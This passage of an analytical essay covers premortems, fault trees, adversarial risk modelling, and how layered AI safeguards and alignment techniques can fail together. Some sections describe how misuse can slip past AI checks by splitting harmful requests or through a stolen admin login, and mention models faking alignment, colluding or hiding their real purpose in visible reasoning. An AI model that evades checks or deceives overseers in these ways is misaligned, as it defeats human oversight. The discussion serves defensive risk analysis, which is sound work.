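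A premortem can also lead people to the wrong kind of cause. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with a total of 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem lowered their confidence, especially compared with people who imagined success. But people who imagined failure more often blamed things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to take steps to improve their results, such as doing more research.

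Luck does matter in basketball, so some of those explanations may have been right. The participants also had no colleagues to point out their mistakes. Still, a bank's managers may have the same tendency when they work back from their own failure, since it is more comfortable to blame a war or a recession than bad lending. In its 2026 exercise, the ECB asked only for geopolitical causes, which would leave out a crisis like Credit Suisse's.

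### Out of sight, out of mind

Boards and supervisors usually review an analysis someone else prepared, so they need to notice what it leaves out. The best-known experiment on this is in *Fault Trees* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, first published in 1978. They gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked how many of every 100 such failures belonged under each branch.

One group saw six branches, such as battery and fuel problems, plus a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw trees with three of the six removed. Everyone read a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed the gap should have put the missing causes under "all other problems".

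Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for the tree without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The share for "all other problems" should have risen sixfold but only doubled, which implies roughly these figures:

| Failures per 100 | Full tree | Pruned tree, with full adjustment | Pruned tree, actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three branches in both trees | 53 | 53 | 84 |
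| Three removed branches | 39 | – | – |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | 16 |

People assigned only about a fifth of the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems" and attributed the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete tree can therefore hide particular causes from reviewers and also make the system look safer to them.

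The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. They were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject gave more accurate answers and were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two branches. An analyst who splits "cyberattack" into "ransomware" and "data theft" could therefore make a board worry more about cyberattacks without any new evidence.

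The right remedy depends on why people overlook the gap. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations. If the missing causes don't come to mind (availability), reviewers should write their own list before they see the tree. If reviewers can't tell which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), the analyst should define the branches more precisely. If they assume that a competent analyst would have included everything important (credibility), somebody should tell them how the analyst made the tree and what it doesn't cover. The 1978 experiment suggests that a general warning isn't enough, because everyone in it had received one. Writing a list first takes little effort and would also stop the first person to speak from setting the agenda, so it is worth doing whichever explanation is right.

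### Students compare three methods

If starting from the failure were enough to find more causes, engineers' backward methods should all do better than their forward ones. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared two backward methods, fault trees and STPA, with a forward one, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts ask how each part could fail and work out what would happen next.

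They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. For each task the students had two hours of training and two hours to write a list of safety requirements for the system's software. These were the average results:

| Method | Starts from | Share of all requirements listed | Share of types covered | Time |
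|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Loss | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | Individual parts | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | Failure | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The forward method came second, between the two backward methods, so the direction of reasoning can't explain the results by itself. STPA may have done best because analysts using it answer specific questions about each instruction, such as whether somebody could give it too late, while analysts building a fault tree have to think of the causes themselves. The task may also have favoured STPA, which is designed to produce requirements, whereas a fault tree produces combinations of faults that somebody still has to turn into requirements.

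Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first percentage "recall", which normally means the share of all correct answers that a method found. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%, which would happen only if no two methods led to the same requirement, or if the researchers counted a shared requirement once for each method. Double counting seems more likely, and in that case the percentages show only the relative lengths of the lists. If all three methods had led to the same 20 requirements, each would have scored 33% despite finding all 20.

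They also describe STPA as less efficient because it took longer. But according to the table, it produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees. The STPA groups used almost all of the two hours, so they might have found more with extra time.

The students agreed on one list per task, so there are only nine lists, three for each method. The differences were statistically significant, but one unusually good or bad group could have had a large effect. The researchers' group was also developing software for STPA, although they didn't tell the students what they expected to find.

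### What about experts?

The students rated their experience of safety analysis as low, and only five had any background in it. Experts who have built fault trees for years would probably work faster and know more ways for a brake to fail. They might also be attached to a familiar method, or so used to a system that they no longer question its design. The experiment with the mechanics shows that experience may offer little protection against gaps. The student results therefore justify testing STPA against other methods with experts, but they don't show that experts would get the same ranking.

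There is little direct evidence from experts. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and academia used ordinary fault trees and a newer version designed to match engineers' models of a system's components. The newer version made no significant difference to the number of correct or incorrect solutions. Both methods work backward from a failure, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helps.

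In 2014, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended safety process, using an aircraft's wheel brakes as the test case. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the standard process had left out, especially ones involving software, people and operations. The comparison is demanding because the standard process includes both fault trees and FMEA. But Leveson invented STPA, and the comparison was a case study rather than an experiment in which teams worked independently.

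### Did the extra causes matter?

The best test of whether people find better causes used a real project with a known history. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that detonates near its target instead of on contact. *The premortem* describes the procedure.

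A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both and suggested more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying serious risks that the people on the original project had missed.

This comes much closer to measuring foresight than counting reasons does. But the 101 people made up only about 17 to 25 teams, and all of them studied the same project. The risks that materialised weren't necessarily the most likely ones, so a team may have lost credit for a sensible warning about something that didn't happen.

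Other researchers compared the premortem with an exercise in which people imagine the worst case. The two exercises produced similar numbers of reasons for failure among 72 people assessing a plan for an engineering task, but the premortem produced more among 82 people assessing a more complex and unfamiliar plan. The exercises produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team with time for both would probably find a wider range of causes than by doing either one twice.

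In a field test with 52 Army cadets, teams planned and carried out six timed exercises, using a premortem for half and a standard military method of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. This is good evidence that a premortem can improve performance on a short task in which mistakes are common and soon become obvious. Bank collapses are much rarer and can take years to develop, so bank managers get far less feedback on whether they prepared for the right cause.

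## Why does plausibility mislead when an adversary chooses the scenario?

An adaptive adversary is someone who observes the defences and chooses the attack accordingly. Defending against the most likely attacks makes such a person more likely to try the others. By contrast, protecting a bank against a fall in house prices doesn't make unemployment rise, so the bank can rank such scenarios by likelihood, deal with the top ones and expect the rest to stay as unlikely as before.

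Suppose *f*(*r*) is the share of attacks that use route *r*, and *p*(*r*, *D*) is the chance that one of them succeeds against a set of defences *D*. If the attackers don't respond to defences, the chance that an attack succeeds is:

sum of *f*(*r*) × *p*(*r*, *D*) over all routes

A change in the defences *D* affects only *p*(*r*, *D*), the chance that route *r* succeeds, unless adversaries adapt, in which case it also changes *f*, the share of attempts that use each route. An adversary who can see every defence and only wants to succeed will pick the route with the highest *p*(*r*, *D*), regardless of how often it was used in the past. A reference distribution based on past attacks shows how attackers responded to the old defences.

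### Two guards and three entrances

A warehouse has a loading bay, a side window and a roof hatch, but only two guards. In the past, 80% of burglars have tried the bay, 15% the window and 5% the roof. Burglars always fail at a guarded entrance and succeed half the time at an unguarded one.

An owner who guards the entrances burglars are most likely to use will guard the bay and the window and leave the roof unguarded. If burglars keep choosing entrances in the same proportions as before, only 5% will try the roof and half of those will get in, a success rate of 2.5%. But if burglars watch the building first, they will all choose the roof and 50% will succeed, which is 20 times the owner's estimate even though the owner's records were accurate.

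Guarding a different pair of entrances wouldn't help, because the third would still be open. The owner could choose the pair at random each night and hide the guards. Each entrance would then be open one night in three, so a burglar who knows the method but not that night's choice would have a 1/3 × 1/2 chance of succeeding, or about 16.7%. No other method does better against this burglar, because with one of the three entrances open each night, at least one must be open on a third of nights or more.

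Random placement is much worse than the fixed defence if burglars don't adapt. A compromise is to guard the bay every night and toss a coin for the other guard's position:

| Defence | Success rate if shares stay fixed | Success rate if burglars adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Bay and window every night | 2.5% | 50% |
| Bay every night, coin toss for the other guard | 5% | 25% |
| Random pair | 16.7% | 16.7% |

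Randomness helps only if the burglars can't find out where the guards are. A burglar who can see the guards, or who can try all three entrances before they move, has a 50% chance under any of these defences.

### The bioterrorism assessment

American risk analysts have argued about this problem since the Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk to guide spending on defences. It used an event tree in which experts assigned probabilities to the terrorists' choices of target and pathogen, much as they would to an earthquake or a reactor failure (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*).

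The Department asked the US National Research Council to review the assessment. In 2008 the council's committee advised against using it for decisions until the Department had corrected its faults, which included mathematical errors. The committee's main objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It thought analysts should work out what terrorists would do after seeing the country's defences, instead of asking experts for a fixed probability.

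A chapter of the National Academies' review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, adds that the experts' probabilities did not reflect how much damage each attack could do. Parnell and colleagues, who all served on the committee, illustrate this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is a little unfair, since any particular plot is unlikely even when some attack is almost certain. The stronger criticism is that terrorists look for the plots that would do the most damage, so those plots should have had higher probabilities.

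The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left it free to decide which ones qualified.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a simpler formula that the Department used for protecting infrastructure. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds and the damage. Cox objected, among other things, that it ignores correlations among the three. Suppose a shop's alarm is off one night in five, and burglars come one night in five and succeed only when it is off. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a successful burglary one night in 25. But if the burglars know when the alarm is off and come only then, they succeed one night in five.

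Chance and strategic risks also call for different spending. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found that a defender facing chance events should concentrate on the sites where spending does the most good, while one facing a strategic attacker should spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the budget proportionally.

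For example, an attack might do 100 units of damage at a port or 60 at a station, and each unit of budget spent at a site reduces the damage there by 10. The defender has six units to spend, and 70% of past attacks were on the port:

| Spending | Average damage if 70% of attacks hit the port | Damage if the attacker picks the worse site |
|---|---|---|
| All six units on the port | 46 | 60 |
| Five on the port, one on the station | 50 | 50 |
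| 70% on the port, 30% on the station | 53 | 58 |

Here, dividing the budget in proportion to past attacks is worse than the five-to-one split against either kind of risk.

### Can experts put odds on a terrorist's choice?

In 2010 Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods against the committee. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism and natural hazards alike.

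Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists act on what *they* know. In one of their examples, a defender ranks five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attacker would then choose the third, and the two ranked most likely would have no chance of happening.

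Keeping the ranking secret would solve that problem, but not the one in their invented record of past attacks:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who has only the totals would protect against A, which seems four times as likely to succeed. But B is easier for both groups. A has the better overall record only because elite attackers nearly always used it. If new defences pushed everyone towards B, and each group kept its success rate, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. (The elite group's rate for B comes from only 11 attacks, so a real analyst should treat it with caution.)

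In another example, terrorists choose between two plans that could each kill a million people. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. If the terrorists choose the plan with the better odds, the defender should protect against B. But suppose they can find out in advance whether B would work. They will then use B 60% of the time and fall back on A the rest of the time. Protecting only against B leaves an expected 180,000 deaths, while partial protection against both leaves 144,000.

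Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists what the attackers might know and minimises the worst expected loss. In this example, that means protecting against both plans. But if the terrorists can't do the research, protecting against both leaves an expected 120,000 deaths, compared with 60,000 for protecting only against B. Protecting against both reduces expected deaths only if the chance that the terrorists can research B is above 62.5%. A defender who thought this unlikely could reasonably concentrate on B.

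They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the terrorists can research both plans, because the terrorists will call off the attack if they learn that neither would work. This is wrong if risk means the chance of a successful attack. Without research, the terrorists would always attack and would succeed 60% of the time. Research would raise the chance of a successful attack to 72%, because they would attack 72% of the time and succeed every time they did.

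Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't consider facts they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is correct, but a counterexample can't show how often real terrorists know something that would reverse a ranking.

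Ezell had also pointed to the high standards set for a US military system that forecasts crises, including 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that simple models could come close to those standards largely by predicting that current conditions would continue. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict, which a defender most needs to predict. Past attack frequencies have a similar weakness because they can't predict when attackers will switch to a new route.

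Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can put a probability on a terrorist's choice. The warehouse owner could usefully estimate a 90% chance that burglars will try the roof once guards cover the bay and the window. But the owner should not use the same probabilities for every placement of the guards. With three entrances and two guards, the owner needs three sets of probabilities, one for each placement. With 20 entrances and 10 guards, there would be 184,756 sets, far too many to ask an expert for, so the owner would need a model of how burglars choose.

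### Modelling the attacker

In attacker-defender optimisation, analysts calculate the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choose the defence that leaves the least damage. The committee's version has three stages. The government invests in defences, *d*. The attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, *a*. The government then limits the damage with a response, *m*, using whatever it has already bought. It could hand out anthrax vaccine, for example, only if it had built up a stockpile. The problem is:

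minimise over *d*, maximise over *a*, minimise over *m*: damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigated(*d*, *a*, *m*)

Analysts have to assume that attackers want to maximise the damage that the defender wants to minimise. If the attackers have some other aim, the damage can't exceed the calculated worst case, but the government may have spent money defending against attacks that nobody wanted to carry out. This version also assumes that attackers can see the defences, which is reasonable for large public investments. In the warehouse, however, it gives every fixed pair of guards a score of 50%, so the analysts would have to add random placements to find anything better.

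Brown, who sat on the committee, helped develop this method. Brown and two colleagues had produced more than a hundred prototype applications by then, but these don't show that the method predicts what terrorists do.

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender puts probabilities on the attacker's possible aims, resources and beliefs, then works out what each possible attacker would do. Suppose the warehouse owner thinks there is a 40% chance that burglars adapt and a 60% chance that they keep choosing entrances in the same proportions as before. The burglars' expected success rate is 21.5% with guards always on the bay and the window, 16.7% with a random pair and 13% with the coin toss. The coin toss is the best of the three whenever the chance that burglars adapt is between about 9% and 58%, so the owner doesn't need a precise estimate.

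This method is more flexible, but it requires judgements about people who hide their intentions. It can also lead to an endless chain of guesses, because the burglar's choice may depend on what the burglar thinks the owner expects. Analysts usually stop after one or two steps.

A simpler method is to rank scenarios by the money, skill, time and access they require of the attacker. Suppose each attempt costs a burglar $500 at the bay, $1,000 at the window and $6,000 at the roof, which requires a skilled climber. If the burglar expects to steal goods worth $10,000 and has a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth $5,000 before costs. Once guards cover the bay and the window, a burglar who knows all this will stay at home, because the roof costs more than the attempt is worth, so the fixed defence would be the right one after all. If burglars have rarely used the roof, they may have overlooked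 it or it may not have been worth the cost, and the owner needs to find out which.

The three methods require these assumptions:

| Method | Attacker's aims | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker-defender optimisation | To do the damage the defender most wants to avoid | Sees the defences and knows what each attack would do |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Several possible aims, each with a probability | Several possible beliefs, each with a probability |
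| Ranking by cost and skill | To succeed as cheaply as possible | Knows the available routes and what each requires |

All three can cover only the attacks somebody has listed. The National Academies' chapter therefore also recommends red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. The largest American terrorism response exercise at the time used attacks scripted in advance, so nobody could change the plan after finding a gap. The chapter warns that although red teaming reveals weaknesses, it doesn't directly show how to divide money among defences.

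### What AI models change for attackers

A new AI model can make a rare kind of attack common by making it cheaper. Suppose a method of cyberattack is rare because it requires an expert programmer, which brings the cost of an attempt to $6,000. If a model could do the programmer's work and cut that cost to $2,000, an attempt worth $5,000 to the attacker would become profitable, even though the record of past attacks would still show the method as rare.

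Jackson and colleagues report evidence from models of cyberattacks that AI can lower the skill novices need, let attackers make more attempts, raise the chance of success at individual steps and help coordinate those steps. The balance of these effects varies by kind of attack, so a developer can't scale up all the old frequencies by the same factor.

They also point out that most AI risk models represent one likely attack path and fixed defences, although attackers and defenders respond to each other during an attack and from month to month. Analysts could model these responses, but would have to estimate many more uncertain numbers. They could instead keep the model simple and update it often, though participants in the researchers' workshop doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

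SaferAI's method resembles the formula that Cox criticised. It multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. Its users can estimate how a new model would change each number. To compare safeguards, they also have to estimate how attackers would respond to each one.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group should write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters should then estimate their probabilities and costs. This should help people consider disasters that have never happened. But the paper starts from a simple insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate. That suits accidents better than attackers who react when a developer closes a route. The researchers extend the model to risks that change over time, and suggest that others could combine it with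 game theory.

Developers' own records can mislead them too. Suppose people send a model 1,000 openly harmful requests and 1,000 requests that split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. If the developer detects 90% of the open requests and 10% of the split ones, its records will show 900 open requests and 100 split ones. Splitting will look nine times rarer than asking openly, even though it is equally common and harder to detect. Jackson and colleagues note a related gap in public data, where the usual databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part.

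Hiding or varying a chatbot's safeguards may help less than it does in the warehouse, because a burglar who fails risks arrest, while a person who fails to misuse a chatbot may lose only a few seconds, or perhaps an account. If the guards' positions were chosen at random again before each attempt, a burglar with a 1 in 6 chance each time would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer that relies on unpredictable safeguards therefore also has to penalize failed attempts, for example by closing accounts or limiting how often people can try.

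A defence that covers every route is more dependable because attackers can't avoid it by switching routes. In the earlier hospital example, stronger defences at the hospital reduce the risk whichever way the criminals get the model's help. Brown and Cox similarly argue for spending on resilience, for example on a power grid that keeps working after damage from an attack, an accident or a storm.

### When likelihood is still a good guide

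Past frequencies remain useful for accidents, because nobody chooses the scenario. A hospital can use them to estimate how often staff will enter a wrong dose, as long as its equipment and procedures stay much the same.

They can also work for attackers who can't learn enough to change their plans. Brown and Cox give a version of the two-plan example in which research moves plan B's chance of success from 60% to either 80% or 40%, and plan A's from 30% to either 35% or 25%. B is better in every case, so the defender can predict the choice without knowing what the attackers learned.

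Evidence about actual attackers can also keep a defender from preparing only for the most frightening attack. In 2006 testimony quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the director of the National Counterproliferation Center said the key questions concern the intentions and capabilities of actual adversaries. The director warned that focusing only on technology can lead people to "speculate on nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality".

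Some attackers may reuse tools they already own or copy a method that worked for someone else, even after a better one appears. A defender can check for this by looking at what happened after an earlier change in the defences. Suppose the warehouse used to have 100 attempted burglaries a year, with 80 at the bay, 15 at the window and 5 at the roof, and the owner then put a guard on the bay. If there are still about 15 attempts at the window and 5 at the roof the next year, few burglars have switched. If those numbers rise sharply, many probably have. The owner should compare the numbers of attempts rather than the shares, because if the burglars at the bay gave up, the window's share would jump from 15% to 75% without anyone switching.

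## When do layered AI safeguards fail together?

AI developers usually rely on several safeguards at once, so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 with ten that each fail 1 time in 10. If the ten fail independently, they will all fail only 1 time in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the risk is 1 in 10, the same as with just one of them.

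Most real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of several components from the same root cause. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of spare components. Banks' rescue plans can fail together in a similar way when all the banks try to sell assets in the same crisis.

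The simplest way to estimate the effect is with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. The model assumes that this cause makes every component in the group fail, as a software manual, PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, explains. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *q*, the chance that they all fail is roughly:

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

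The first term is the chance of the common cause, and the second is the chance that all the safeguards fail separately. Suppose that *q* and β are both 0.1. With three safeguards, the total is about 0.0107. With ten, it is 0.0100, which is no better than a single safeguard that fails 1 time in 100. The extra seven reduce only the second term, which was already small.

### One condition that disables three checks

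In the earlier hospital example, the request filter, the answer filter and the account review all miss with a probability of 0.001 if they are independent. Now suppose that a faulty software update could disable all three, and that this has a probability of 0.01. The chance that all three miss is then:

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.011

That is 11 times the earlier figure, and it raises the chance of a shutdown from about 0.0033 to 0.0063.

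The analyst adds the update to the fault tree by replacing each check's basic event with an OR gate, as PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* describes. Each check then fails either on its own or because the faulty update disables it. This creates a minimal cut set with two events, the faulty update and the failure of the hospital's defences. Without the update, getting past the checks and into the hospital required four events.

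Testing each check separately would barely reveal the problem. The request filter's miss rate would rise from 10% to 10.9%, which a developer could easily put down to chance. But the update completely changes which improvements are worth making:

| Improvement | Chance of shutdown | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0063 | – |
| Halve each check's own miss rate | 0.0060 | 4% |
| Add a fourth check that the update also disables | 0.0060 | 4% |
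| Halve the chance of a faulty update | 0.0048 | 24% |
| Add a fourth check that the update doesn't affect | 0.0033 | 47% |

Each version of the fourth check misses 1 attack in 10 when used alone, but one is 11 times as useful as the other because it keeps working when the other checks fail.

### Separate programmers, the same mistakes

Safeguards can also fail together when nothing connects them. The classic evidence comes from software, where engineers had hoped to make systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the versions would fail independently. (This is the same Leveson who later developed STPA.)

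Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals show an incoming missile. The students worked alone from the same specification. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. Every program was correct more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. They did so 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

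Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked them up from the same teacher. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would lead different people to make mistakes in the same places.

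Unconnected checks can fail together because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise, and two unconnected checks each miss half of the hard requests and none of the easy ones. Each check then misses 5% of all harmful requests. A quarter of the hard requests get past both checks, which is 2.5% of all harmful requests. This is ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two checks' overall miss rates.

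When proponents of multiple versions criticised the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed their work. They had concluded only that several versions might still be better than one, but by less than the theory predicts. They had tested only one problem, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines. They also counted every case in which at least two of the 27 programs failed, whereas layered safeguards fail only if every layer does.

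Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two automated checks on AI agents each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. Both checks missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if they had failed independently.

A developer can therefore learn a lot by running all its checks on the same cases and counting how often they all miss. But this can't confirm the lowest failure rates claimed for layered safeguards. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. To be 95% confident that ten safeguards fail together less than once in 10 billion cases, a tester would need about 30 billion trials without a joint failure.

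N-version programming is becoming popular again. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have started experimenting with producing many versions, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, they may share the same errors, as the students' programs did.

### Which alignment techniques share a weakness?

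The hospital's three checks guard against people who misuse a model. Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques, which aim to make the model itself behave safely. They compare seven:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback): people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- **RLAIF**: an AI model gives the ratings, following principles that people have written.
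- **Weak-to-strong generalisation**: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than the supervisor.
- **Debate**: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering**: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Scientist AI**: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
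- **Iterated amplification**: a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined result to train a stronger one.

For each technique, they consider seven conditions that could make it fail. In their results, a cross means that the condition could defeat the technique, a dash means that it shouldn't, and a question mark means that the answer is unclear:

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
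|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | – | – | – | ? | – | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ? | – |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | – | – |
| AI systems collude | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ? | – |
| Training on one narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
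| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training methods, but the same five conditions could make all three fail. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone would be very risky. Scientist AI and amplification avoid most of those conditions but cost much more, so Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such work. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only the last condition in the table could make both fail. That condition could make six of the seven techniques fail, so it is one of their research priorities.

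They say researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. A second fails only 5% of the time, but mostly when the first does, so they fail together 4% of the time. A third fails 20% of the time but independently of the first, so those two fail together only 2% of the time, which makes the third the better addition.

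The recommendation is sound, but the table is a weak guide to which techniques meet it. A cross shows that a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. Two techniques that share five crosses might fail together less often than two that share only one, if the five conditions are rare and the one is likely and usually defeats both techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only one cross but could often fail together, since nobody yet understands well how training carries over to new situations.

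Some of the table's entries also conflict with Dung and Mai's text. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness of amplification, but Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both. Going by the text, four conditions could make amplification fail, compared with two for representation engineering, so amplification would no longer be among the techniques with the fewest weaknesses. They also describe extreme capability as a definite weakness of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark there.

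In practice, layers help only if a developer can use them together, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained with debate or amplification. They call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and safety testing. Those safeguards may well fail in different conditions from the training methods, so a developer that uses them could be better protected than the table suggests.

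### Starting from the joint failure

An analyst can look for shared conditions by assuming that the catastrophe has happened and asking what must have been true for every safeguard to fail. In the hospital example, the network is down, the group used the hosted model, and all three checks failed. For each check, the analyst lists the possible reasons it failed, then looks for reasons that appear on more than one list. An ordinary fault tree can hide these overlaps because different teams may analyse different branches and describe the same cause in different words.

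Working backward also changes which causes look important. If three checks each independently miss 1 attack in 10, all three will miss the same attack 1 time in 1,000. A faulty update with a 1 in 100 chance of disabling all three would therefore cause about 91% of joint failures (0.01/0.011), even though it seems a minor worry beforehand next to a filter that misses 1 attack in 10. If the update's chance were only 1 in 1,000, it would still cause about half of them.

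Nuclear engineers start with groups of similar components. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, members of such a group usually resemble one another in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI safeguards, the analyst might ask who built each one, which data and model it uses, who can switch it off and when it is running. In the hospital example, the answers might be:

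| Shared condition | Request filter | Answer filter | Account review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, with no examples of this kind of attack | Misses | Misses | Works |
| Same base model, which misunderstands the request | Misses | Misses | Misses if the model chooses which accounts to review |
| One stolen administrator login | Off | Off | Off |
| Pressure to meet a release deadline | Staff loosen it | Staff loosen it | Staff postpone it |
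| Reliance on the model's visible reasoning, which omits the real purpose | Works | Misses | Misses |

(A base model is a general model that developers adapt for particular jobs. Visible reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and the table assumes that the answer filter and the account review both use it.)

A condition that leaves one check working does much less harm. If gaps in the training data have a 1 in 100 chance of defeating both filters, but the account review still catches four attacks in five, the probability that all three checks miss an attack is about 0.003 instead of 0.011. The developer should therefore worry most about the login and the deadline, unless they are much less likely than the other conditions.

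A stolen login and staff loosening the filters to meet a deadline are also the hardest causes to find by testing. If the developer sends the checks thousands of harmful requests, it may discover a kind that both filters miss. But neither of those conditions is present during the test, so the checks may appear independent. Somebody has to think of the conditions, because the test won't reveal them.

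The probabilities also depend on the shared condition arising by chance. If attackers find a kind of request that gets past all three checks, they can use it every time. The chance of a shutdown is then 0.3, the chance that the hospital's own defences fail.

Removing a shared condition can have drawbacks. Using a different base model for each check costs more, and the second-best model may miss more attacks. Separate administrator logins are cheaper and don't make any check less accurate.

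### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

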